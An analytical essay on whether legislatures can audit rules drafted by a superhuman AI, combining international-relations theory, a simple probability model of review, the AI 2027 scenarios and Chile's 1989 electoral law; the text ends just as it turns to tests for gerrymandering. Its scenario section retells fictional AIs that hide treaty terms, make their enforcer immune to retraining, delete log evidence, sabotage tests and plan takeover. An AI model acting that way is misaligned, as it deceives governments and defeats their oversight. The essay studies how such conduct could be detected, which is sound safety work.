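# Can humans audit institutions designed by a superhuman AI?

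## Why a promise of restraint depends on being able to read the rules

Auditing an institution means checking whether its rules do what their author claims. An institution here is a lasting set of rules that fixes who decides what, who gets what, and how the rules themselves can change. Constitutions, treaties and company charters are examples. The designer writes the rules, and the reviewer has to accept, reject or amend them, usually with a poorer idea than the designer of how they will work out. Economists use the term mechanism design for choosing such rules so that people who pursue their own interests still produce a desired outcome. Parents do this when they let one child cut the cake and the other choose the first slice, which gives the child who cuts a reason to cut evenly.

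An AI that was far better than people at mechanism design, law and economic forecasting could propose institutions for governments to adopt, including ones meant to limit the AI itself. In the AI 2027 scenarios, AIs even write a treaty for rival governments. Legislators would have to decide whether the proposed limits would actually constrain the AI, or whether the rules would leave it with more power after a decade or two. No legislature has yet had to review such a constitution, but weaker parties have often had to judge rules written by stronger ones, and scholars of international relations have argued for a quarter of a century about what makes a strong party's promise of restraint credible.

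### The institutional bargain

*After Victory* (2001), by the political scientist G. John Ikenberry, gives the best-known account of why a powerful state would limit its own power. It examines the settlements that followed great wars, above all those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A state that has just won such a war can dominate the others, leave them to their disputes, or try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that they accept. Ikenberry thinks that winners have generally had reason to want the lasting order. However, weaker states will not join one while they fear that the winner will dominate or abandon them.

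So the winner joins institutions that limit how it can use its power, and in return the weaker states commit themselves to arrangements that suit it. Ikenberry, in *Getting Hegemony Right*, calls this an institutional bargain. After 1945, the United States gave up some of its ability to act alone. Its partners also gave up some autonomy, and American power became more restrained and easier for them to rely on. Dean Rusk, then secretary of state, told a Senate committee in 1965 that the country had more than 4,300 treaties and international agreements. Each one limited its freedom of action, he said, but the country benefited because it could predict what others were going to do.

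Ikenberry writes that leading states "lock in" a favorable order, trading short-term gains for longer-term ones. Profiting from its own rules therefore does not by itself make a designer a cheat. In his account, a constitutional order differs from plain domination because its institutions "limit the returns to power" by stopping a party that wins today from using the win to make its advantage permanent. Losers can live with such an order because their losses are limited and temporary.

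Schweller (2001), in his review *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised the book as a "hugely successful first step" but doubted its central idea, that binding institutions effectively limit a dominant power. He argued that an institution that is an instrument of the strong state can bind weak states but hardly the strong state itself, while one that is independent of the strong state has no means of constraining it. Henry Nau quotes this argument in Jervis, Nau and Schweller, *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002), an exchange of letters about the review.

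Glaser (2019), in *A Flawed Framework*, restates the objection in terms of stakes. Breaking a commitment damages a powerful state's reputation and may weaken a norm that the state will want later. When enough is at stake, that damage looks small, especially because states give the future less weight than the present. These high-stakes cases are also the ones in which a weak state needs the commitment to hold. Schweller had listed times when Washington ignored its allies, including Eisenhower's refusal to support Britain and France over Suez and Nixon's opening to China without consulting Japan. Glaser grants that these examples are not central, since in none of them did the strong state turn on its own allies. He finds a better test in West Germany. After the Second World War, Britain and France could have tried to contain a recovering Germany inside a purely European institution, as some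 American officials wanted. They declined because they did not believe the institution would hold, and asked for American power instead.

Yet the same European governments accepted American troops on their own soil. Glaser, much like Schweller, argues that they believed American intentions were benign because the country was a democracy and had long been reluctant to get involved in European security. On this view, the institutions did little to reassure them.

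In the 2002 exchange, Robert Jervis conceded that institutions are too weak to stop a major power at the moment of decision, but argued that they act earlier, by shaping what the power wants and what tools it has. His example came from domestic politics. The British, German and American militaries disliked chemical weapons and neglected them between the wars, so leaders in the Second World War had much less reason to use them. Schweller answered that such a claim is very hard to disprove, because its defender can always reply that there would have been more violations without the institution. He proposed testing whether violations become rarer over time, even while the leading power declines, as they should if institutions reshape states. That test is reasonable for a historian but not much use to a government deciding whether to sign.

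Ikenberry later revisited these debates in *Reflections on After Victory*, but his original argument already contained his best answer to Schweller's doubt. He thought American restraint was credible largely because outsiders could watch it, not because treaties were reassuring by themselves. Open political systems make the use of power "more visible and easy to anticipate" (Ikenberry 2001, *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy*). *Getting Hegemony Right* compares the United States to a giant corporation seeking foreign investors, which will attract more of them if it keeps its books by accepted accounting principles. The press and the opposition party give foreign governments information about what Washington intends, and those governments can send lobbyists to influence it. The settlement of 1815 had little of this openness. On Ikenberry's reading, a proposed general guarantee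 of security failed then mainly because the states involved could not make binding commitments, and Tsar Alexander's highly personal foreign policy was the most visible sign of that inability.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In Ikenberry's account, weak states look at the limits on American power, while in Schweller's and Glaser's they look at American intentions. In both accounts, the bargain works only if the weaker side can tell a real limit from an apparent one, or at least a restrained rule-maker from an unrestrained one. French and Japanese diplomats could attempt that because they were roughly as good at forecasting politics as the Americans they were watching. A legislature may not be as good at it as an AI.

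### Neutral on paper

Rules with very different effects can look alike. A rule is formally neutral if it names no favored party and treats everyone alike on paper. A police force that accepts only recruits taller than 173 centimeters applies the same rule to every applicant, but the rule excludes most women. Some electoral laws work the same way on a larger scale, including the one that Chile's outgoing military government left behind for the 1989 elections.

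Entrenching rules preserve or increase their designer's power in the long run and make that power hard to remove. Suppose the founder of a tennis club writes a constitution under which the committee nominates all candidates for its own vacant seats and any amendment needs the committee's consent. Both clauses have respectable purposes, to get experienced candidates and to prevent hasty changes, and plenty of honest constitutions contain one or the other. Together they allow the founder's friends, once on the committee, to choose their own successors for as long as the club lasts. The constitution is formally neutral, since it never names the founder, but it still entrenches the founder's power. A member who reads it clause by clause may well vote for it.

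### What an approval is worth

A short calculation gives the size of the problem. Let half of all designers be restrained and the other half not. Restrained designers offer rules that really limit them, and these always pass review. The others offer entrenching rules, which pass with probability *q*. When a set of rules has passed, the chance that its designer is restrained is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*q*), which simplifies to 1 / (1 + *q*).

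If reviewers catch nine entrenching proposals in ten, *q* is 0.1 and a pass raises the chance from 50% to 91%. If they catch one in ten, *q* is 0.9 and the chance rises only to 53%. If they catch none, *q* is 1 and the chance stays at 50%, so a reviewer who cannot tell the two kinds of rules apart learns nothing from the offer, however generous it looks.

When a proposal passes review, the odds that its designer is restrained are multiplied by 1/*q*, whatever they were before. A suspicious reviewer who thinks only one designer in ten is restrained, and who has a good test (*q* = 0.1), ends at 53%, the same as the trusting reviewer with the bad test. Suspicion doesn't make up for a poor test, and neither does strictness. If restrained rules pass only with probability *r*, the multiplier becomes *r*/*q*, so when a committee rejects two thirds of all proposals, good and bad alike, a pass leaves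 the odds unchanged. Adding reviewers who miss the same proposals doesn't help either. Two independent checks with *q* = 0.3 together let through 9% of entrenching proposals, while two checks that miss the same ones let through 30%, the same as one check alone.

How small *q* has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose being stuck with entrenching rules is twenty times as bad as having a real restraint is good. If the two kinds of proposal are equally likely at the outset, accepting one that has passed review is worth the risk only if 1/*q* exceeds 20, so reviewers must catch more than 95% of entrenching proposals. They must catch an even larger share when rules are harder to undo, and entrenching rules are hard to undo by definition.

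Dependence can raise *q* as well as ignorance. Glaser argues that a dominant state can get very lopsided terms without threatening force, simply by being willing to walk away, because a weaker state that needs the alliance may have little choice. Steil's *The Paradox America Can No Longer Sustain* quotes a speech in which Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said governments like his had known that the story of the rules-based order was "partially false" and that the strongest would exempt themselves when convenient. They went along because the fiction was useful and American power supplied things they wanted, including open sea lanes and a stable financial system. Reviewers in that position approve rules whose defects they can see. A government that badly wanted what an AI had to offer could do the same, and its approval would then be poor evidence that the rules were sound, even if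 its analysts were excellent.

### Where the designer has to be better

An AI's intelligence affects the calculation only through *q*, and not every kind of superiority raises *q*. Merely drafting faster than people would not, because reviewers who face a ten-thousand-page code can take more time, hire more readers, or refuse to consider anything longer than a hundred pages.

None of that helps much if the designer's advantage lies in forecasting the effects of rules. Such a designer can predict who will hold power under the rules in twenty years, and a reviewer cannot, even after understanding every clause. The reviewer is like someone who learned chess last week and is looking at a grandmaster's game. The beginner can confirm that every move was legal but can't tell which side is winning. The designer only needs to be superhuman in this narrow sense for the problem to arise. It may be ordinary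 at many things, and may even forecast badly in general, as long as it foresees what reviewers miss on the few points that decide who keeps control.

### What to check, and when

Reviewers can look for the trouble in the text of the rules, in their effects, or in their designer. Checking the text means reading the rules, or formally verifying them with software that proves properties of them, to see whether they match the designer's claims. At the tennis club, this check would correctly confirm that the founder has no special vote. Checking the effects means forecasting, simulating or measuring who gains. A member could play the club's elections forward for ten years on paper and see who ends up on the committee. This depends on how well the member can predict other people, so a forecasting gap damages this check most directly. Checking the designer means examining how it chose the rules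 and what it was aiming at. The evidence may be records, explanations or, for an AI, its internal workings. The founder's discarded drafts might include one with open nominations and a note explaining why the founder rejected it. Glaser's Europeans made a rough check of the designer when they relied on America's form of government and past conduct.

The timing of an audit matters as much as the choice of check. An audit before adoption has to rely on predictions, but the reviewer can still say no, as Britain and France did to the European solution for Germany. An audit after adoption can use results, which are much better evidence, but by then the reviewer is living under the rules.

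The postwar monetary system shows what that can mean. Other countries had linked their currencies to the dollar, and in Ikenberry's telling this let the United States print money for foreign wars and domestic spending, and go deeply into debt, without the pain that other states would have felt. Charles de Gaulle understood the arrangement and complained bitterly about it in the 1960s, but most of America's allies went on holding dollars because they feared that a collapse of the currency might lead Washington to bring its troops home. Glaser gives a more general reason why late findings have so little force. Big institutions are hard to build and therefore hard to rebuild, so in the short run a member can usually obey the existing order or violate it, but cannot replace it with a revised one. Under entrenching rules, members are in an even worse position because the designer has kept the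 power to revise the rules.

### The same result without a liar

The calculation divided designers into restrained and unrestrained, but institutions can favor one party without anyone plotting it. Ikenberry finds that the American order arose as much by accident as by grand design. Free traders, supporters of the United Nations and geopolitical strategists each built part of it, with different aims, and the result still left the United States at the center.

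An AI could also come to write rules that entrench it through a more mechanical process. A developer might train it to design institutions by having it produce many drafts and reinforcing the ones reviewers approve. Some drafts would give the AI a modest role, while others would have it administer more programs, settle more disputes and produce more of the forecasts officials rely on. If the AI does this work well, reviewers will tend to prefer the more expansive drafts, because the benefits appear early and the government only later becomes unable to manage without the system. Suppose reviewers approve 80% of the modest drafts and 90% of the expansive ones, and each round of training produces the two kinds in proportion to the number approved in the previous round. The expansive drafts would then grow from half of the total to about 76% after ten rounds.

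Reviewers chose the rules in this process one approval at a time, judging them by the effects they could see. The AI never misled anyone or wanted power, so an investigator who searched its internal workings for a plan to deceive the reviewers would find none. The investigator would learn more from the drafts the reviewers rejected.

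## A treaty written by AIs: the AI 2027 scenarios

Forecasters have already imagined a treaty written by AIs in some detail. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story of how AI might overtake people. It has one ending in which the United States races China to superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every mental task, and another in which the United States slows down first. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later variant from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has three American companies nearly tied and a dangerous AI that resists shutdown. In both endings and the variant, AIs draft a settlement between rival powers and design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it.

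The repetition is weak evidence that events would go this way. The 2026 scenario takes Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* because its author tried two other endings and ran into problems with both. The author admits not knowing whether this shows a lack of imagination or something real. The *AI 2027* team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, which are good for finding holes in a plot but can't show how likely it is. The stories are better read as arguments that, under certain assumptions, governments would sign a treaty that works against them.

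### From arms race to treaty

In the race ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds Agent-4, a misaligned AI, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. Researchers find warning signs, but an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. In 2028 Agent-5 reaches an understanding with DeepCent-2, a misaligned Chinese AI, and each persuades its own country to arm against the other country.

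By 2029 both governments want to end their arms buildup. Their AIs propose that each country replace its AI with a common successor, Consensus-1, that would help America, China and everyone else flourish. The two AIs design Consensus-1 and its hardware together, but they give it their own goals, so the treaty is a compromise between the AIs rather than between the governments. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone.

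The *AI 2027* slowdown ending has only one misaligned designer. OpenBrain shelves Agent-4 and builds Safer-4, whose alignment training works. Without telling its government, DeepCent-2 offers to betray China. The two AIs divide the resources of space, with most going to Safer-4, and write a public "decoy treaty" that gives both countries nearly everything they want. Consensus-1 enforces both the decoy and the secret agreement, and no later order or retraining can stop it from doing so. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Around 2030, the Chinese leadership falls to a coup that the AIs had planned for years.

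In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 escapes, persuades more than a dozen governments to use it, and works with a Chinese AI called Deep-2. They then negotiate with Elara-3, an aligned American AI. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the last 25% for the United States and its allies. The White House knows about the split and accepts it, but every other government believes it is signing an AI arms control treaty. As in Ikenberry's bargain, the weaker parties accept an order they prefer to conflict, but here most of them have not seen its main terms.

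### What the inspectors could see

The signatories inspect each other. In the race ending, international monitors watch America replace its chips, and China follows a similar procedure. In the slowdown ending, both countries convert their chip factories to make tamper-evident chips that can run only treaty-compliant AIs. The 2026 treaty is harsher at first. Its members shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new model. Inspectors from several nations work inside the data centers.

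These measures would be a good way for each country to find out whether the other is cheating. Inspectors could confirm that Washington and Beijing both run Consensus-1, but the inspections wouldn't show either country what Consensus-1 is trying to do.

Reading the public treaty wouldn't help much either, because the terms that matter are in the enforcer's goals. In the tennis club, by contrast, every clause was in plain view. A leaked message or a good enough look inside Consensus-1 would expose the fraud, but a leak wouldn't help against a designer who had published everything and simply foresaw the results better. The fictional governments have the easier job in that respect, though even the AIs in the 2026 scenario are not entirely sure that they have built their agreement into Consensus-1's goals.

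The remaining option is to check the designer, which people try in both endings where one side has an aligned AI. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats say they could prove DeepCent-2 is misaligned if they had access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. China suspects a trick and refuses. It does agree to tests that Safer-4 designed, using older Chinese models to build and run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, since it has effectively been running security in China's data centers.

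Testing plays a larger part in the 2026 scenario. After a whistleblower reveals concerns about Agent-4, the president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to examine each other. In a week they run hundreds of tests that human researchers would have needed months to devise. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3. Human scientists find the results ambiguous.

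Although the test is uncertain, Washington is willing to act on a probability and shuts Agent-4 down because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. In Beijing, researchers ask Deep-1, the forerunner of Deep-2 and already Agent-4's ally, to help them interpret the same published findings, and most come to lean toward the view that Agent-4 is the better aligned of the two. Agent-4 later tells dozens of governments that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. A clear test result would have made that story much harder to believe, and without host countries Agent-4 would have had little to bargain with.

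### What the stories have to assume

All three versions need at least one misaligned designer that is good enough at alignment to give a successor the goals it wants, which its own developers failed to do. They also need AIs with different goals to make a deal and keep it secret. *AI 2027* suggests that the AIs could trust each other because, once most of a country's chips run Consensus-1, a government that broke the treaty would have to fight its own infrastructure. A critique, *AI 2027 Response*, argues that it is implausible for Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart to cooperate, because their power is so unequal and negotiation has its own difficulties. If that is right, rival AIs might expose each other, which would give human reviewers some of the evidence they lack.

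Another assumption is that governments still have to consent. The commentary on the 2026 scenario gives three reasons why the deceived leaders consent: they think the treaty is much narrower than it is, they are too far behind the AIs to get credible commitments from them, and they have few options besides war. A better audit would address the first reason and perhaps the second, but not the third.

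Finally, the reviewers have to depend on AI advice. Before Agent-5's public release, a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) shows that Agent-5 would always refuse malicious requests. In their notes to the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that this safety case is true. But it covers only misuse by people, not Agent-5's own goals, so an audit can be correct and still miss the danger.

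Washington relies on AI advice about as heavily as Beijing does, and in two of the three versions it learns the treaty's real terms because its adviser is honest. The plot works only if reviewers depend on the designer or one of the designer's allies. A government would be in a much better position if it had a capable adviser with no stake in the treaty and could tell that it did.

### Why a dominant AI would bother

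An AI that can write rules no human sees through can probably do other things that humans can't stop. It might hack weapons systems, build its own or talk officials into handing over control, and then it would not need a constitution. This objection applies to the race ending. AI 2027 calls December 2027 probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future, and the treaty comes more than a year later. By then Agent-5 has less reason to worry about getting humans to sign than about a war with its Chinese rival. Consensus-1 is mainly a way for the two AIs to avoid fighting each other, while humans mostly watch.

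Disguise makes more sense earlier, while the AI still needs human consent, hardware or cooperation. In late 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it works through existing institutions. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Agent-5 can wait a few years and lose only a small fraction of what it hopes to gain from space, whereas it could lose everything in a failed coup, because humans are still ahead in physical capabilities and have nuclear weapons.

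In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of a successful takeover at 10%, while the treaty promises them a combined 75% of space. Suppose they care only about how much of space they get, and would get none if the treaty collapsed. They should then prefer the treaty as long as its chance of holding is above 0.10/0.75, or about 13%. If the treaty had a 90% chance of holding, force would be the better choice only if its chance of success were above 0.9 × 0.75, or about 68%. So an AI that would probably win a fight may still prefer a treaty, and it has a reason to hide the terms from anyone who would refuse them.

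The scenarios suggest different lengths for this period, which begins when an AI can write rules that reviewers can't see through and ends when the AI no longer needs what people supply. In the slowdown ending, replacing the chips takes several months. In the 2026 scenario, making enough of them takes nearly a year. In the race ending, about two and a half years pass between the arrival of Agent-5 and the attack, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the robot economy depends heavily on the human one at first. *AI 2027* also says that the leap to superhuman AI could be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. Applying the same factor to those two and a half years gives a range from six months to more than twelve years.

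Several years seems more likely than several weeks. Drafting laws takes knowledge and computing power, but mines, factories and armies have to be built, and an AI might not master both at the same time. It could be far better than any legislature at predicting the effects of a constitution while still relying on people to keep its power stations running. The objection is good against fears about an AI that already controls everything, but much weaker in the years before that, when governments would be writing most of the rules.

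The forecasters recommend making the deal early. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments act before superintelligence exists and delay it from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the countries keep the whole arrangement reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the forecasters' call for a "verified slowdown." Compared with the Consensus-1 treaties, this plan lets governments settle the main terms while they can still judge them, and change them if they prove wrong. But the slower pace could also lengthen the period in which an AI gains from disguise, so later amendments would need as much care as the original terms.

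### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could end up with institutions they can't influence, even if no AI planned it. States look after their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work everywhere, other states could become less responsive too.

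Lawmaking would change gradually. Politicians would ask AIs what legislation to pass, how to write it, and eventually what existing law means. Elections and oversight boards would continue, but the boards might need more AI to review decisions too complex for people. Each AI could be doing exactly what its users asked. The change would come through many purchases and delegations that each looked sensible, so a legislature would have no treaty to reject. Any country that held back would risk falling behind its rivals.

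Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has told stories that fall between this account and *AI 2027*. In his *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), AI systems invest in companies based on complicated forecasts and audits that AI systems also produce. These systems are misaligned, but they don't conspire against people early on. An institution in such a world can pass its audits without any secret agreement between AIs, because the audits reward the same good appearances that the AIs learned to produce. Christiano considers the story somewhat pessimistic, and expects alignment to be easier and the outcome better. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he adds that people who deploy an AI today often have to understand it quite well, but that AI could take over this work too.

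An outside observer would find it hard to tell whether people were losing influence through gradual drift or because an AI had planned it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in legal processes and AI's share of the economy. These measures would be useful warnings, but they would rise in both cases. In the race ending of AI 2027, someone watching in 2028 would see a popular AI that mostly followed the rules and kept gaining responsibility. The evidence against it would be circumstantial, such as advice that tended to play down options that went against its interests.

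Investigators could learn more by asking several unrelated AIs to draft the same law and comparing the results. If ordinary incentives caused the tilt, most of the drafts should tilt the same way, whereas a hidden aim should show up mainly in one system's draft. This test fails if the systems share an aim or collude, as they do in *AI 2027*. Investigators could also tell the AI that reviewers will study the budget clauses closely and skim the rules on appointments, then tell it the opposite. If the clauses that favor the AI kept moving to the part it expected to get less scrutiny, that would be strong evidence of design, because competitive pressure doesn't depend on where reviewers look. But an AI that recognized the test could behave well until it was over.

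Individual clauses are weaker evidence. Under drift, each step should offer an immediate benefit to some agency or company, so a provision that helps only the AI is suspicious. Consensus-1's protection against retraining may not be such a provision, because honest governments could also want it to keep each other from reprogramming the enforcer. Secret messages between AIs would be better evidence, as would signs of a hidden aim in an AI's internal workings, which researchers have begun to test for in experiments.

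Investigators could also replace the AI that writes the rules and see what happens. If the old system had a hidden aim, an honest replacement should not add more clauses that serve it, even if the existing ones are hard to remove. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the incentives, the replacement would still take over more of the work because its users would keep asking it to.

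## Chile's 1989 electoral law and the tests used on district maps

Chile's military government, which took power in a coup in 1973, wrote the electoral law for the congress that would follow it. On 5 October 1988, Chileans voted on whether to give General Augusto Pinochet eight more years as president. About 55% voted No and 43% voted Yes. On 26 May 1989, ahead of congressional elections that December, the ruling junta passed a law that gave the lower house 60 districts with two seats each. Researchers later obtained some of the calculations behind the law, so this is a rare chance to compare what outsiders could work out about a set of rules with what the designers were trying to do.

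### The two-seat rule

Under the law, a party or coalition could run a list of two candidates in each two-seat district. Each voter picked one candidate, and the votes for both candidates on a list were added together. The leading list won both seats only if it had more than twice as many votes as the second list. Otherwise, each of the two lists won one seat, which went to its more popular candidate. When only two lists competed, a list needed a little over a third of the vote to be sure of one seat and more than two thirds to win both.

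Suppose the center-left gets 57% in every district and the right gets 43%. The center-left has less than double the right's vote, so the two sides split every district and win 60 of the 120 seats each. If each seat had its own district, the center-left would win all 120. Proportional representation, which matches seats to the national vote, would give the center-left 68 seats and the right 52, eight fewer than the right wins under the two-seat rule. The right could also lose more than a fifth of its voters to the center-left before it lost a seat.

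The rule named no party, and the center-left would have received the same bonus if the right had been ahead by 57 to 43. Checking the text would therefore have found nothing false or one-sided. The rule helped the right because the right was in second place, as the government had just learned from the plebiscite.

The electoral law was also hard to remove. The 1980 constitution required four sevenths of both houses to change such a law, and three fifths or two thirds to change the constitution itself. Nine senators were appointed. *Origins of the Chilean Binominal Election System* (Pastor, 2004) calls the electoral law the linchpin of this arrangement, because a bloc with close to half the seats could veto any change to the rule that had given it those seats.

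The Senate elections worked the same way. In western Santiago in 1989, the center-left candidates Andrés Zaldívar and Ricardo Lagos finished first and second, with 31.3% and 30.6% of the vote. Jaime Guzmán, who had led the drafting of Pinochet's constitution, finished third with 17.2%. The center-left list had about 808,000 votes and the right's list about 424,000. The center-left was some 40,000 votes short of double the right's total, so Guzmán took the second seat instead of Lagos.

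### What the planners were calculating

The best evidence about the designers comes from Siavelis and Polga-Hecimovich (2013), in *Here's the Bias! A (Re-)Reassessment of the Chilean Electoral System*, a conference paper that appeared in the journal *Electoral Studies* two years later. A person who asked to remain anonymous gave them copies of simulations that the national planning office had never released. Officials had used each municipality's plebiscite result to test three different ways of grouping the municipalities into 60 districts. For each map, they counted the seats the right would win if people voted as they had in the plebiscite. They then repeated the count with the Yes side losing 5%, 10% or 15% of its votes, or gaining 5% or 10%.

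The officials wrote that they wanted to know which map offered the largest "margin of security", which they defined as the distance between the Yes vote and 33.4%, the minimum for one seat. Siavelis and Polga-Hecimovich ran the same simulations on the map that became law. The right's simulated seat totals, out of 120, are as follows.

| Map | Same votes as 1988 | Yes loses 5% | Yes loses 10% | Yes loses 15% |
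|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original project | 59 | 58 | 50 | 45 |
| Interior ministry | 58 | 56 | 48 | 44 |
| Planning office | 60 | 60 | 50 | 46 |
| Adopted map | 60 | 57 | 49 | 45 |

On the adopted map, 43% of the vote would have won exactly half the seats. The Yes vote was above a third in every district, though sometimes only just. It was closest to a third in district 45, where No had 73,925 votes and Yes had 39,149, so No was about 4,400 votes short of doubling the Yes total.

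A safer map was available to the right. Under the planning office's own version, the right would have kept 60 seats even after a 5% loss of votes. But the choice of map affected the result much less than the choice of the two-seat rule. On the plebiscite votes, changing the map changed the right's total by at most two seats. If the same 60 districts had each elected only the winner, the right would have won 15 seats, a quarter of the chamber instead of half.

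A member of the design team, who also asked for anonymity, told the researchers in 2012 that the military authorities had ordered a system that favored the right, and that "we would have been fools not to". The team had five instructions: respect the historical regions, keep municipalities whole, make districts contiguous, avoid wild differences in population, and maximize the right's electoral fortunes. Anyone with an atlas could have confirmed that the map met the first three.

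The population instruction allowed districts of very different sizes. Navia and Rojas estimate in *Representación y Tamaño de los Distritos Electorales en Chile, 1988-2004* (2005) that the smallest district had 76,096 inhabitants in 1988 and the largest 407,361, so a resident of the smallest had more than five times the representation of a resident of the largest. The 15 districts where Yes won averaged about 98,000 registered voters, compared with 132,000 in the 45 where No won. Across all 60 districts, the correlation between population and the No vote was 0.495. Santiago's region got 32 seats, although its population would have entitled it to about 45.

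Some of this would have happened without any plot. The smallest district covered the whole of Aysén, a nearly empty region in the far south, and rural areas in Chile lean right. The old congress had also overrepresented the countryside, because it still allocated seats by the 1930 population despite later censuses. But sparse population can't explain why one Santiago district had 168,000 inhabitants and another 407,000. The old map was also a poor standard for judging the new one. In August 1988 the government told the junta in a technical report that the proposed districts did not leave the central regions short of seats compared with 1973. Navia and Rojas call this misleading, because the 1973 map was so distorted that a new one could be badly skewed and still look no worse.

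### Why the election results did not settle the question

The political scientist Cesar Zucco challenged the standard account in *Where's the Bias?* (2007), which found only very weak evidence that the system had favored the right in the elections from 1989 to 2001. The 1989 results are consistent with this finding, because both coalitions gained about six points at the expense of smaller lists. The center-left won 57.5% of the seats with 51.5% of the vote, and the right won 40% of the seats with 34.2% of the vote.

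Another measure of the bias is the number of votes each side needed per seat. If the plebiscite votes had been cast in a congressional election, the center-left would have needed 66,126 votes per seat and the right 51,985, a difference of 27%. In the 1989 election, the figures were 50,720 and 48,591, a difference of 4%. By this measure, the right's advantage was small, although the designers had aimed for a large one.

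Other researchers found more bias. *Electoral Engineering in Chile* (1998) analyzed the 1989 and 1993 elections and concluded that the system favored the right as intended. Carey (2016), in *Malapportionment and Ideological Bias in Chilean Electoral Districts*, found that unequal district sizes helped the right in the first elections but not after 2000. Aleman, Calvo and Cabezas (2021), in *Coalition incentives and party bias in Chile*, used a model of multiparty competition and found a significant bias toward the main parties of the right.

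The disagreement is partly about whether to measure proportionality by coalition or by party. The results look fairly proportional for coalitions and much less so for parties. The Communists won about 5% of the vote but no seats in 2001 and 2005. In 2009 they joined the center-left's lists and won three seats with 2%. Analysts also have to choose which elections to use. Zucco's figures came from votes cast after the law was in force, when the right's support had changed and the parties had adapted to the rules.

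Zucco also argued that a government determined to help the right could have picked a better system. He simulated elections in which the right averaged 43% of the vote, with a standard deviation of ten points across districts. Two-seat districts gave it 41.86% of the seats, and ten-seat districts gave it 42.30%. Siavelis and Polga-Hecimovich reply that nobody would have risked larger districts for a gain of less than half a point. Larger districts would have let small left-wing parties win seats on their own, which the government wanted to prevent.

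Their stronger reply is that Zucco assumed the wrong spread of votes across districts. Under his assumption, the right's support falls below a third in roughly one district in six, and it wins no seats there. On the real map its support never fell that low, so it gets 50% of the seats instead of 42%. Zucco assumed a bell-shaped spread because the district figures weren't public, but the designers had those figures and could move municipalities between districts until none fell below a third.

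Pastor's history also complicates the case against the designers. Arturo Marín, a lawyer who was secretary to a government committee, proposed the two-seat rule in 1984, so the government did not invent it in a panic after losing the plebiscite, as many people assumed. Marín blamed proportional representation for the crowded and polarized party system that preceded the coup, and expected two-seat districts to push politicians into two moderate blocs. People can hold that view without caring who wins. But Marín also rejected single-seat districts because the opposition would probably have taken every seat, and technicians hired after the plebiscite redrew the map within days of being hired.

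The final law replaced a plan, then before the junta, that would have split Chile into four large regions with equal representation and left Santiago with far fewer seats. Pastor judged the new law arguably much better for the opposition. A reviewer comparing the two drafts would have reported an improvement.

Officials could have chosen the two-seat rule either to reduce the number of parties or to help the right, and election results can't show which they intended. The planning documents do provide evidence of their intent, because someone who only wanted fewer parties had no reason to calculate how far the right stood above 33.4% in each rival map. But the documents can't show how large the advantage turned out to be, so Zucco could be right that the later results were close to neutral and still be wrong about the design.

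### A bad forecast and a durable law

The designers expected the right to keep roughly the 43% it had won in the plebiscite, but it got 34% in 1989. The planning office's most pessimistic simulation had the right losing 15% of its votes, leaving it with about 37%, so the real result was worse than anything the officials had tested. They had worked in secret on small computers, because the more powerful machines were mostly in universities. Smaller lists protected the right by taking about 14% of the vote, some of it from the center-left, which won both seats in only nine districts.

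The opposition also benefited from a late amendment, which may have helped it more than any complaint about the district boundaries. After hearing from the political parties, including the Christian Democrats, the junta allowed several parties to share a list, so the center-left parties could pool their votes. Siavelis and Polga-Hecimovich think that Pinochet had been counting on those parties not to unite.

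None of this got rid of the law. Niemann Peralta's *A comprehensive approach to the study of electoral reform* (2021) reports that 26 attempts to change the system failed before one succeeded in 2015. By then, street protests had made political reform a national demand, the right had split, and the center-left had won the presidency and majorities in both houses. Under the current rules, in use since 2017, voters elect 155 deputies from 28 districts with three to eight seats each (Election Passport). Aleman and colleagues find that the reform eliminated the bias toward the right.

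The designers misjudged their own side's vote by nine points, yet their system stayed in force for a quarter of a century. The law had no expiry date, and its opponents had to win enough seats under it to repeal it. A designer that forecast the vote better would have had a larger advantage and the same means of protecting it.

The opposition was not fooled either. Soon after the government announced the plan, Lagos publicly attacked it, saying the government had redrawn the districts in light of the plebiscite to help its own side. He was correct, but the opposition had no veto over the law and accepted the wider settlement to secure a peaceful transition. Like the allies who went along with lopsided American rules, it accepted the terms more out of dependence than ignorance. For a reviewer who does have a veto, the harder problem is getting evidence as good as the planning documents without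 waiting decades for a leak.

### Comparing a map with computer-drawn alternatives

Gerrymandering is the drawing of district lines for political advantage. American researchers have developed a way to test maps for it without relying on leaked documents. They needed a test because geography can also cause lopsided results. Democrats, for example, tend to live close together in cities, so they can win fewer seats than their votes suggest even if nobody draws the lines against them.

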